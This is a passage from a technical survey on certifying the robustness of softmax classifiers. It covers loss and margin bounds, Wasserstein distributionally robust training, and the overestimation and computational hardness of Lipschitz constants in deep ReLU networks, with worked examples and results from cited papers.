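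With two classes, the bound on the loss is also exact, because there is only one margin and some perturbation in the ball lowers it by the full εd. The worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−m + εd)), which is below log 2 exactly when ε < m/d, so the loss and the margin give the same radius.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) tests this two-class case on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst perturbation in ℓ∞ changes every pixel by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Because this attack is the exact worst case, the result is also a certificate that about 1% of the images are safe against every change of that size.

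The position of εd inside the exponential also affects training. If m is much larger than εd, the term has almost no effect on the loss. If m is much smaller, the loss is close to −m + εd, so εd acts as an added penalty. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports that with ε around 0.25, a logistic regression model spends much of its training in the second case. The penalty then behaves much like an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights.

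With three or more classes, the bound can exceed the true worst loss, because it allows a different perturbation for each competitor. In the example it stays below log 2 as long as

exp(−2 + 4ε) + exp(−3 + 3ε) < 1,

which holds up to ε = 0.447. Part of the remaining gap to 0.5 comes from the threshold. In ℓ∞, where the bound on the loss is exact for this input, the radius is still 0.447. At ε = 0.47, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation leaves class 1 with a probability of 0.478 and class 2 with 0.424. The prediction is still correct, although the loss is above log 2.

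This effect can be severe when there are many classes. If 999 competitors all have margin m and distance d, the certified radius from the bound is (m − log 999)/d, while the exact radius is m/d. The bound therefore certifies nothing when m is 6.9 or less. Checking that each term exp(−m_j + εd_j) is below 1, instead of checking their sum, gives the exact radius, so it is the better way to certify the predicted class. The sum is useful for bounding the loss itself, or how much confidence the classifier can lose.

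### The certificates compared

The table gives the ℓ2 radius that each method certifies for the example input.

| Quantity | How the method limits its change | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| All margins | A separate weight distance for each competitor | 0.500 |
| Smallest margin | Spectral norm of the centred W | 0.393 |
| Smallest margin | Spectral norm of W | 0.227 |
| Probability gap | Spectral norm of the centred W | 0.287 |
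| Probability gap | Spectral norm of W | 0.165 |
| Loss | Exact worst loss in the ball | 0.487 |
| Loss | Separate worst case for each margin | 0.447 |
| Loss | Growth of the odds | 0.422 |
| Loss | Gradient and curvature | 0.340 |
| Loss | Half the Lipschitz constant | 0.262 |
| Loss | Lipschitz constant | 0.131 |

For the smallest margin, most of the shortfall comes from the component that all class weight vectors share. Centring removes it and recovers 0.166 of the missing 0.273. Nearly all the rest comes from the distance between classes 2 and 3, which does not affect a prediction of class 1.

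The plain loss certificate falls short of the exact radius by 0.369. The log 2 threshold accounts for only 0.013 of this gap. Allowing a different perturbation for each competitor adds 0.040, and replacing the separate weight distances with the largest one adds 0.025. The remaining 0.291 comes from using the steepest possible slope along the whole path.

The same differences appear in the upper bounds on the loss. For perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.2, they are as follows.

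| Method | Highest loss | Lowest probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 0.970 | 0.379 |
| Gradient and curvature | 0.390 | 0.677 |
| Growth of the odds | 0.345 | 0.708 |
| Separate worst case for each margin | 0.331 | 0.718 |
| Actual worst case | 0.302 | 0.739 |

The Lipschitz bound is above log 2, so it cannot show that the prediction stays the same, while the other bounds easily do. The curvature bound is too high mainly because it uses the maximum curvature over all possible inputs.

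## Worst-case loss over a set of distributions

A certified radius covers one input at a time. In use, a whole stream of inputs can drift away from the training data, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner, and the relevant measure is then the average loss on the new data. Distributionally robust training prepares for this by choosing the weights that minimise the highest average loss over all distributions close to the training data. If closeness is measured by how far inputs move on average, and inputs can lie anywhere, then for a linear softmax classifier this highest average loss equals the training loss plus the largest average movement allowed times the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

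### The Wasserstein ball

The empirical distribution of a training set with N labelled inputs (x_i, y_i) gives each one probability 1/N. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare it to the work needed to reshape one pile of dirt into another. For example, moving half of the probability by 0.4 and leaving the rest in place gives a distribution at most 0.2 from the original.

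The Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the empirical one. Suppose first that labels stay fixed, so that probability can move between inputs but not between labels. If the loss is convex and Lipschitz in x, and x can be any vector of d numbers, then

sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(x, y)] = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i) + rL.

Here E_Q is the average under the distribution Q, and L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the loss among the labels in the training set. For softmax cross-entropy, L is the largest D_y, where D_y is the distance from w_y to the farthest other class weight vector. Distributionally robust training is therefore ordinary training with the added penalty rL, and the whole objective is convex in the weights.

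If the training set in the three-class example consists only of the input (1, 0.5) with label 1, the highest average loss for r = 0.2 in ℓ2 is 0.170 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.970. This value is exact for distributions, but it was only a Lipschitz upper bound in the earlier case of a single perturbed input, where the true maximum loss was 0.302.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved an early version of the equality for two classes in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015). *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) contains another early version, for convex losses in general. In 2018, Cranko and colleagues extended the logistic regression result to any number of classes, with softmax as their example.

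### Proof of the equality

The upper bound does not require convexity. Any distribution in the ball can be reached by moving the probability mass of the training data an average distance of at most r. Moving mass a distance s raises the loss on it by at most Ls, so the average loss rises by at most rL.

To show that nothing smaller works, put a price λ on each unit of distance. Strong duality, which Kuhn and colleagues state for a broad class of losses, turns the search over distributions into a search over this one number:

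sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/N) Σ_i sup over x of [ℓ(x, y_i) − λ‖x − x_i‖] }.

Every λ gives an upper bound, because the bracket is the largest value of the loss minus the movement penalty for probability mass starting at x_i, and the total penalty is at most λr. By duality, the λ that minimizes the bound makes it exact.

If λ is at least L, moving x away from x_i raises the loss by no more than the penalty. The bracket is therefore largest at x = x_i, where it equals ℓ(x_i, y_i), and the whole expression equals the training loss plus λr. In this range, λ = L gives the smallest value.

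If λ is below L, convexity comes in. For some label y in the training set, there is a point v at which the gradient g of the loss has dual norm greater than λ. Let u be a direction of size 1 with g · u = ‖g‖_*. The loss lies on or above its tangent plane at v, so for any training input x_i with label y,

ℓ(x_i + tu, y) ≥ ℓ(v, y) + g · (x_i − v) + t‖g‖_*.

The right side grows faster than λt as t increases, so the bracket has no upper bound and the expression is infinite. The minimum is therefore at λ = L, which proves the equality.

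The same inequality shows which distributions come close to the supremum. Move a share r/t of the total probability from x_i to x_i + tu, with t large enough that x_i has that much probability to give. The average distance is r, and the average loss rises by

(r/t) [ℓ(x_i + tu, y) − ℓ(x_i, y)].

As t grows, this approaches a limit of at least r‖g‖_*, and a suitable choice of v brings ‖g‖_* as close to L as desired. Approaching the worst case therefore means moving a smaller and smaller share of the data further and further away. No distribution attains the supremum for softmax cross-entropy, because the slope is always below L.

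Convexity only ensures that once the loss reaches a steep slope, it stays at least that steep farther in the same direction. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, replace convexity for linear predictors with the condition that the slope approaches the Lipschitz constant far from the origin. As written, their condition covers both directions. The logistic loss meets it in only one direction, but that is enough for the proof. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) has a similar condition for general losses, requiring the average slope from some fixed point to increasingly distant points to approach the Lipschitz constant.

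### A two-class case

Suppose two classes have weight vectors a distance 1 apart, and every training input has margin 2. The loss on each input is log(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.127, and moving an input by t in the worst direction raises its loss to log(1 + exp(t − 2)). With r = 0.5, the formula gives a highest average loss of 0.627. The table shows that moving a smaller share of the data further, at the same average distance, brings the average loss closer to this value.

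| Distance moved | Share of data moved | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.201 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.268 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.419 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.521 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.616 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.626 |

The distributions with the highest loss hardly affect accuracy. In the last row, the classifier errs on one input in 2,000, but the loss on that input is 998. Moving inputs only as far as the decision boundary, at distance 2, causes the most errors, so a budget of 0.5 causes errors on 25% of the data. When inputs have different exact radii, the highest error rate comes from moving those with the smallest radii first until the budget runs out. For two classes, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute the highest error rate with a linear program, which can also account for wrong labels.

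Averages over the worst cases are even more sensitive. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level 5% is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) bounds the increase in CVaR over a type-1 ball by rL/0.05, or 20 times the increase in the ordinary average. In the two-class case, CVaR is therefore at most 10.127, and using the whole budget on the worst 5% of the data comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

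### Distributional risk and adversarial risk

An attacker who may change every input by at most r is much more limited than one who only has to keep the average change below r. The first attacker can raise the average loss no higher than the adversarial risk, which is the average of the worst losses within distance r of each input. In the two-class case, this is 0.201 (top row of the table), while the distributional risk, which applies to the second attacker, is 0.627.

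Cranko and colleagues proved in 2018 that adversarial risk never exceeds distributional risk for the same r. A penalty of rL therefore also protects against attacks on individual inputs, but it can greatly overestimate their effect. For very small r, the distributional risk rises at rate L, whereas the adversarial risk rises only at the slope of the loss at the training inputs. With two classes and margin m, the ratio of the two rates is 1 + exp(m), which is 8.4 for a margin of 2 and 149 for a margin of 5. The overestimate is therefore worst for inputs that the classifier gets right with high confidence. The two risks agree if the loss rises at its steepest rate from every training input, as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) does when all margins are below 1.

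Cranko and colleagues (2020) consider an intermediate attacker, who can move some inputs farther than others as long as the average distance is at most r. Suppose r = 0.5 and there are 100 different training inputs, all with margin 2. The attacker does the most damage by moving one input by 50 and leaving the rest in place, which gives an average loss of 0.606. With a single training input, the attacker can move it by at most 0.5, and the loss is again 0.201.

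They prove that this attacker achieves the full distributional risk if the data distribution lies on a compact set on which the loss is continuous, and no single input has positive probability. They add that training sets qualify because finite sets are compact, but a training set violates the second condition, since each of its inputs has positive probability. The attacker has to move each input as a whole, while a change of distribution can split its probability among several points. The equality can therefore fail, as in the case with one training input, where the attacker achieves 0.201 and the distributional risk is 0.627.

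Their simulation compared the Lipschitz-penalised loss with the adversarial risk for 100 random classifiers built from Gaussian kernels on MNIST images. The two values were close, but the classifiers had random coefficients, so the simulation does not measure the gap for trained classifiers with large margins.

### Bounded inputs

The worst-case distributions in the proof require moving inputs arbitrarily far, which is impossible for images with bounded pixel values. For example, two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart in ℓ2 distance. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* therefore proves equality only when inputs range over the whole space, and an upper bound otherwise.

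Suppose inputs in the two-class case can move by at most 3 in the harmful direction. Because the loss is convex, it rises most per unit of distance when an input moves the full distance. In the worst distribution, a sixth of the data therefore moves by 3, where the loss is 1.313, and the rest stays in place. The average loss is 0.325, about half the formula's value. Replacing L with the steepest slope within the permitted range, 0.731, lowers the formula's value only to 0.492.

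In 2020 Cranko and colleagues recommended computing the Lipschitz constant on the set of images alone, and remarked that their result stays tight there. For a convex loss, this would mean that the equality still holds. However, it does not hold in general if the shifted data must also be images. For example, if the training set contains only the image with the highest possible loss, no distribution over images has a higher average loss, but the formula still adds rL.

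Even within these limits, a type-1 ball allows drastic changes. With a radius of 0.5, it contains distributions in which one image in 56 is replaced by any other image, since 28/56 = 0.5. The ball is therefore a reasonable model of occasional gross corruption but a poor model of a small disturbance that affects all images alike.

### When labels can change too

Training labels are often wrong, so Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let probability move from one label to the other, at a cost of κ in addition to the distance between inputs. Flipping the label of an input with margin m raises the logistic loss by exactly m. If the two class weight vectors are a distance d apart in the dual norm, the highest average loss becomes

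(1/N) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i) + min over λ ≥ d of { λr + (1/N) Σ_i max(0, m_i − λκ) }.

As κ grows, the last sum disappears and the penalty rd remains. Regularised logistic regression, which penalises a norm of the weights, is therefore distributionally robust training with fully trusted labels. The penalty's strength is the radius of the ball, and its norm is the dual of the norm used to measure changes in the inputs.

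With κ = 1 and r = 0.5, the highest average loss in the two-class case is 1.127 instead of 0.627. The worst distribution flips half of the labels, which uses up the budget, and each flip adds 2 to the loss. For the same budget, relabelling an input raises the average loss more than moving it far away if m/κ is greater than d, or equivalently if κ is less than the distance to the decision boundary, m/d. Relabelling therefore raises the loss most for the inputs that the classifier gets right by the largest margin.

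The 2018 theorem of Cranko and colleagues allows any number of classes and any distance between labels, so confusing a cat with a dog can cost less than confusing a cat with a truck. The highest average loss is the smallest value of

λr + (1/N) Σ_i max over y of [ℓ(x_i, y) − λκ d(y, y_i)]

for λ at least as large as the Lipschitz constants of the labels in the training data. For softmax, changing a label from y_i to k raises the loss by the margin between the two classes, as it does for two classes.

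The lower limit on λ needs a correction unless the training data contain every class. When labels can change, λ must be at least as large as the constant of every possible label. In the three-class example with the single input (1, 0.5) and label 1, the uncorrected limit is 4, and for r = 0.2 and κ = 10 the theorem gives 0.970. The true value is 1.170, because a distribution can relabel a tiny share of the data as class 2 and then move it far away, where the loss for that label rises at a rate close to 5. As the share shrinks, relabelling uses a negligible part of r.

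### The slack for losses that are not convex

For a non-convex loss, the training loss plus rL is still an upper bound, but it can be too high. Cranko and colleagues bound the excess, or slack, with the convex envelope of the loss, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. The equality holds for the envelope, and the loss is at least as large as the envelope. If L_c is the envelope's Lipschitz constant and G is the average gap between the loss and its envelope on the training data, the highest average loss is therefore at least the training loss plus rL_c − G. It is also at least the training loss itself, since the data need not move at all. Together these give

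slack ≤ rL − max(0, rL_c − G).

For a convex loss, L_c = L and G = 0, so the slack is zero. The other extreme is a loss with an upper limit, such as cross-entropy capped at 5. The only convex functions below it on the whole space are constants, so L_c = 0 and the bound on the slack is rL, which is uninformative.

The bound on the slack can also be positive when the slack is zero. For example, the W-shaped loss | |t| − 1 | is 1 at the only training input, t = 0. Its envelope, max(0, |t| − 1), also has Lipschitz constant 1 but is zero at t = 0. For r = 0.5, the bound allows a slack of up to 0.5. The actual slack is zero because the loss rises at slope 1 for all t above 1, so moving a tiny share of the data far away brings the average arbitrarily close to 1.5. In their results, Gao and colleagues replace convexity with this condition on the slope at distant points.

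### Training with these penalties

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared plain logistic regression with two robust versions, one that assumes the labels are correct and one that allows for wrong labels (κ = 1). They used six two-class problems, three with medical or radar data and three with pairs of MNIST digits, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Compared with assuming correct labels, allowing for wrong ones improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points and reduced the CVaR of the loss by 4% to 43%. For the digits 4 and 9, with 1,000 training images, accuracy was 93.7% for the plain method, 94.6% when labels were assumed correct and 95.1% with κ = 1. The CVaR was 8.7, 1.45 and 1.09 respectively, so most of the reduction came from the ordinary penalty, which is already present when labels are assumed correct.

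The radius must be neither too small nor too large. In one simulation with ten features, 100 training examples and true weights of length 1, a radius of 0.1 or more drove the weights almost to zero. The classifier gave each class a probability of about one half, so its loss was about log 2 on every input.

In theory, one can choose the radius so that the ball contains the true data distribution with, for example, 95% probability. The worst-case training loss is then an upper limit on the true average loss with the same probability. However, with n features and N training examples, the required radius shrinks only like N^(−1/n) for large N. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, in general, no distribution on N points can approach the true one faster. With ten features, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, the factor N^(−1/784)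 is 0.986 with 60,000 images.

Much smaller radii seem to be enough in practice. In another simulation with ten features, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that the worst-case training loss exceeded the test loss in 95% of runs with radii of about 0.2, 0.02 and 0.003 for 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, respectively. The true distribution is far outside the ball of radius 0.003, because the features are independent Gaussian variables and a new input typically lies at an ℓ∞ distance of about 1 from the nearest of 1,000 training inputs. The 95% therefore cannot be the probability that the ball contains the true distribution, as they interpret it. The worst-case loss could still exceed the test loss because one fixed classifier's average loss is much easier to estimate than a whole distribution.

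For more than two classes, Chen and Paschalidis use the same type-1 ball, set the distance between labels so large that label changes hardly matter, and minimise the upper bound given by their matrix-norm penalties. In the simulation described earlier, the outliers have extra correlated noise that doubles the variance of each feature, but the same relation between features and labels. Over ten runs with 60 test examples each, the average loss was 0.81 and 0.78 with the two penalties, compared with 0.79 to 0.90 for four other methods. The average over the worst fifth of cases was 1.29 and 1.28, compared with 1.30 to 1.52. The best competitor, which penalises the sum of all absolute weights, had an average loss of 0.79 and a worst-fifth average of 1.30, so the robust penalties made almost no difference to the loss. The experiment did not include the exact penalty.

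Chen and Paschalidis also prove an upper bound on the loss for new data, but it is of little use at this sample size. With three classes, 100 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the training loss by at least 0.82, even if all weights are zero. By comparison, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. The bound also assumes bounded features and new data from the training distribution, so it does not cover the outliers in the experiment.

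### Concave certificates

A single Lipschitz constant describes how fast the loss rises at its steepest, but not how long it keeps rising. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces it with a function. For each training input, let Δ_i(t) be the largest increase in the loss within distance t, and let Δ(t) be the largest of these over all training inputs. The certificate uses C, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below Δ:

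highest average loss ≤ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i) + C(r).

Moving probability mass a distance s raises its loss by at most Δ(s), and hence by at most C(s). Since C is concave, the average of C(s) is at most C of the average distance. That distance is at most r and C never decreases, so the average loss rises by at most C(r). This argument does not require the loss to be convex or to have a finite Lipschitz constant. If the loss does have Lipschitz constant L, then Δ(t) ≤ Lt and C(r) ≤ rL, so the new bound is never worse than the old one.

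Chu also proves a lower bound. Moving a share r/t of the probability at each training input by a distance t, for the best t ≥ r, raises the average loss by at least

(1/N) Σ_i sup over t ≥ r of (r/t) Δ_i(t).

For a linear softmax classifier with unbounded inputs, the certificate does not improve. In the two-class case, Δ(t) is convex and its slope approaches 1, so the smallest concave function above it is the line C(t) = t, and the certificate is again 0.627. Chu's list of common layers and losses also shows no improvement for linear layers and cross-entropy.

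The certificate does help when inputs are bounded. If inputs can move by at most 3, Δ stops increasing at 1.186, and C rises in a straight line from zero to that value, then stays flat. At r = 0.5, C equals 0.198, which gives a highest average loss of 0.325. The lower bound is also 0.325, so the certificate is exact here.

Chu's result also covers Wasserstein balls of other types. A type-p ball limits the average of the p-th power of the distance to r^p, which penalizes long moves more heavily. The certificate is then the smallest concave function that is at least Δ(t^(1/p)), evaluated at r^p. For p = 2 in the two-class case, Δ(√t) is already concave, so the certificate is Δ(0.5) and the highest average loss is 0.201, the same as for an attacker who can move every input by at most 0.5. Long moves no longer help the attacker, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance while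 the loss grows only in proportion to the distance. In the limit of infinite p, no input can move further than r, and for a continuous loss the certificate is the adversarial risk.

Gao and colleagues had already shown that for p above 1 and small r, distributional robustness is roughly equivalent to penalizing the size of the loss gradient at the training inputs. For p = 2 in the two-class case, this approximation gives 0.127 + 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.187, which is below the true 0.201. Chu stresses that the gradient penalty is not a guarantee.

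Computing Δ exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so Chu combines simpler concave functions, one for each layer. These help most with layers whose output levels off, such as tanh layers. Chu tested them on a small tanh network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations in the road network. For average changes of up to 0.001, the resulting bound was tighter than the Lipschitz bound.

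However, Chu's function for softmax is too small. It is the function for the sigmoid, which starts with a slope of 1/4 instead of the correct softmax constant of 1/2. The error affects bounds for networks with softmax inside, as in attention layers, but not the bound for the cross-entropy loss, which Chu treats separately.

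## What remains of the analysis in a deep network

Most deep classifiers end in a linear softmax layer. The earlier layers, or encoder φ, turn an input x into features φ(x), and the last layer, or head, computes the scores z = Wφ(x) + b. Everything proved for the linear classifier still holds with φ(x) in place of x. The loss is convex in the features, and for label y its Lipschitz constant with respect to them is at most D_y, the largest distance from w_y to another class weight vector. As a function of x, however, the loss is usually not convex, and its Lipschitz constant also depends on how fast φ(x) changes with x, which is hard to compute.

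### Convex in the features but not in the input

Encoders alternate linear layers with simple nonlinear functions called activations. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A single ReLU can make the loss non-convex in the input. For example, if an input x has the feature φ(x) = ReLU(x), and classes 1 and 2 have scores φ(x) and 0, the loss when class 1 is correct is log(1 + exp(−φ(x))). This loss is 0.693 at x = −1 and 0.313 at x = 1, which average 0.503. At the midpoint x = 0 it is 0.693, which is above the average, so the loss is not convex.

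The loss is also no longer guaranteed to rise along the gradient. At x = 0.5 the loss is 0.474 and its slope is −0.378. If the loss were convex, moving 2 to the left would raise it to at least 1.229. It is only 0.693 there, because the feature is zero for negative x.

In a deep network, checking only the corners of the attacker's region is no longer enough, because the loss can be highest inside the region. For example, two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose there are two classes, the correct class has score |x|, and the other has score 0. On the interval from −1 to 1, the loss is then 0.313 at both ends but 0.693 in the middle.

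In the single-ReLU example, the loss remains convex in x if class 2 is correct, because it is then log(1 + exp(φ(x))), an increasing convex function of a convex feature. Feature-convex networks, described below, are designed to use this asymmetry between the classes.

### Carrying a Wasserstein ball through the encoder

If a loss is convex in its inputs and the inputs are unrestricted, the highest average loss over a Wasserstein ball equals the training loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant. Cranko and colleagues extended part of this result to deep networks in 2018 by posing the problem in feature space.

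Suppose a shifted distribution of inputs lies within distance r of the training data, so that some plan moves the probability there at an average distance of at most r. If Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder, moving an input from x to x′ moves its features by at most Lip(φ)‖x − x′‖. The same plan therefore moves the features by at most r·Lip(φ) on average. Every distribution in the input ball of radius r thus becomes a distribution in a feature ball of radius r·Lip(φ). Since the loss is convex in the features, the equality applies to that larger ball and gives

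highest average loss ≤ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i) + r · Lip(φ) · L,

where L is the largest D_y among the training labels and labels stay fixed. If labels can change, the cost of a change must also be multiplied by Lip(φ), so that it uses up the same share of the budget as before.

The result is only an upper bound, because the feature ball contains distributions that no inputs produce. In the single-ReLU example with one training input, x = 1, labeled class 1, the bound for r = 0.5 is 0.313 + 0.5 = 0.813. The true maximum is 0.503, which an attacker reaches by moving half of the probability to x = 0. A higher loss would require a negative feature, which a ReLU never outputs.

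In a deep network, as with the linear classifier, the upper bound holds without convexity. Convexity shows that the bound is exact for the problem in feature space, but not for the original problem.

To get a value they can compute, Cranko and colleagues replace the network's Lipschitz constant with the product of the operator norms of its l layers. They then replace the product with the average of the l-th powers of the norms, which is easier to use as a training penalty because it is a sum. The average equals the product only if all the norms are equal. For two layers with norms 2 and 8, the product is 16 and the average of the squares is 34.

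### Why multiplying layer norms overestimates

The product of the layer norms is a valid Lipschitz constant because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. It is exact only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

For example, let the three-class linear classifier from the earlier sections be the head of a network with the encoder

φ(x) = (ReLU(2x₁), ReLU(x₂/2)).

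The encoder then maps the input (0.5, 1) to the features (1, 0.5) used earlier. The encoder's matrix has spectral norm 2 and the head's has 6.24, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of the scores is 12.5. When both ReLUs are active, the network multiplies the input by a matrix with rows (6, 2), (6, 0) and (0, 2), whose spectral norm is 8.61. Switching a ReLU off sets a column of this matrix to zero, which cannot increase the norm, so the exact constant is 8.61. The product bound is too large because the encoder stretches the first coordinate most, while the head is more sensitive to the second.

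The effect on certified radii is larger. The smallest margin is 2, so the product bound certifies a radius of 2/(√2 × 12.5) = 0.11. Dividing the head's exact radius in feature space, 0.5, by the encoder's constant, 2, gives a better bound of 0.25. The true radius is larger, at 0.5, because reaching the closest boundary in feature space, the one with class 2, requires changing the second feature, which responds slowly to the input.

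Inactive ReLUs also reduce the true constant. In the network for |x|, the hidden layer sends x to the pair (x, −x) and the output layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The true constant is 1, because the two ReLUs are never active at the same time.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how large the combined effect can be. A ReLU layer between two linear layers can only keep or delete individual coordinates, which limits its ability to align the first layer's most stretched direction with the next layer's most sensitive one. For two random directions in a high-dimensional space, the best choice of coordinates gives an overlap of only 1/π, about 0.32, compared with 1 for perfect alignment. If each linear layer has one dominant direction and these directions are unrelated, each ReLU layer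 reduces the bound by a factor of π. With five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be about 97 times too large. In trained networks the directions are not independent and the other directions also matter, so the calculation illustrates the effect but does not predict its size.

Their method SeqLip uses this observation. It splits the matrix of each middle layer into two factors, so that every ReLU layer has one factor on each side. For each ReLU layer, it finds the pattern of active units that gives the largest norm, then multiplies these norms across layers. With only one ReLU layer, as in the two examples above, SeqLip gives the exact constants, 8.61 and 1.

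Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, require a different rule. Luo and colleagues bound a network with branches by multiplying the Lipschitz constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. For a residual block x + h(x), this gives 1 + Lip(h). A chain of 50 such blocks, each with Lip(h) = 1, has a bound of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, and is zero if h(x) = −x.

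### How large the gap is in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux computed both bounds for convolutional networks they trained on MNIST. They also searched for the input at which each network changes fastest, which gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Fastest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
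| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

With the product bound for ten layers, the certified radius would be only about 0.0000016, even for a margin of 10. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million, while SeqLip gave about 5.5 million.

Part of the gap in the table could come from a poor search. Scaman and Virmaux therefore also trained networks with only two inputs, for which a fine grid comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. With ten layers, the grid gave 17, SeqLip gave 2,463 and the product gave 19,248. Most of the gap here is overestimation, and this overestimation grows quickly with depth.

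Jordan and Dimakis (2020) made a comparison with the exact constant in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. Their method, LipMIP, describes the network and its gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU has one such variable to indicate whether it is on or off, and a general-purpose solver finds the combination with the largest gradient. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound on the constant.

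The comparison uses the ℓ∞ norm on inputs and small networks with three hidden layers. One group of networks distinguishes the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and its constants apply to balls of size 0.1 around images. The other group has ten inputs and uses synthetic data, and its constants apply to a whole unit cube. The table gives each estimate's average error relative to the exact constant.

| Method | How it works | MNIST | Synthetic |
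|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Samples gradients and extrapolates to their maximum | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | Lets the on/off variables take values between 0 and 1 | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Bounds each entry of the gradient separately | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Solves a convex problem based on limits on the activations' slopes | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | Searches for the worst ReLU pattern between neighbouring layers | +120% | +99% |
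| Product | Multiplies the layer norms | +213% | +997% |

Among the methods that guarantee an upper bound, LipLP comes closest on MNIST and LipSDP on the synthetic data. The figures for the product include a factor of √d for converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, so they do not measure the misalignment of layers alone. CLEVER has the smallest error on both problems, but its estimate for MNIST is too low, so a radius based on it would be about 1.6 times too large and would not be a certificate. Jordan and Dimakis also class SeqLip as a heuristic, because in large layers it searches for the worst pattern by gradient ascent and may miss it.

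The exact method took 69 seconds on average for the MNIST networks, which have only 60 hidden units, while the product took less than a millisecond. Jordan and Dimakis also used the exact method to track the constant in networks trained on synthetic data. The constant rose during training, and the errors of the estimates grew with it. Adversarial training kept the constant lowest. Penalising the squared weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, led to a higher constant than no penalty.

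### The complexity of computing the constant

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers and one ReLU layer. The proof resembles the hardness argument for the worst loss of a linear classifier. Let σ be the list of zeros and ones that records which ReLUs are active. For a suitable choice of weights, every pattern σ occurs at some input, and the squared length of the gradient is

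Σ_i (h_i · σ)²,

where the vectors h_i can be chosen freely. Finding the largest gradient therefore means maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, which is a known NP-hard problem. No method can compute the constant of every such network in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard for inputs measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. They start from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is the largest group of nodes with no edge between any two of them. Their network has one input per node, which it clips to the range from −1 to 1. It also has one ReLU per node, which is active only if that node's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. The ReLUs of two neighbouring nodes are therefore never active together. The output weights are chosen so that each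 active ReLU adds exactly 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The largest possible norm, which is the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ inputs, therefore equals the size of the largest independent set. A similar construction covers ℓ1.

They conclude that no polynomial-time method can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a network with d inputs within a factor of d^(1−c), for any c > 0. For a thousand inputs and c = 0.1, this factor is about 500.

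Jordan and Dimakis state this theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Luo and colleagues repeat the theorem with the same condition. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so the theorem as stated has lost its support.

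However, its proof does not need the hypothesis. The construction only shows that approximating Lipschitz constants is at least as hard as approximating the largest independent set. Jordan and Dimakis cite a 2007 theorem by David Zuckerman that the latter is NP-hard within such a factor. The inapproximability result therefore still holds under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, which remains an open question. The NP-hardness result of Scaman and Virmaux also still holds, because it does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation does remove a reason to believe that exact computation must take exponential time in the worst case.

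These theorems are worst-case results, so they do not rule out good bounds for networks with a convenient structure. One response is to build networks whose Lipschitz constant is known from the start.

### Bounds that hold near one input

A certificate for one image needs a Lipschitz constant only for the region around that image, where many ReLUs may not switch between active and inactive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use this to tighten the bound given by the product of the layers' norms.

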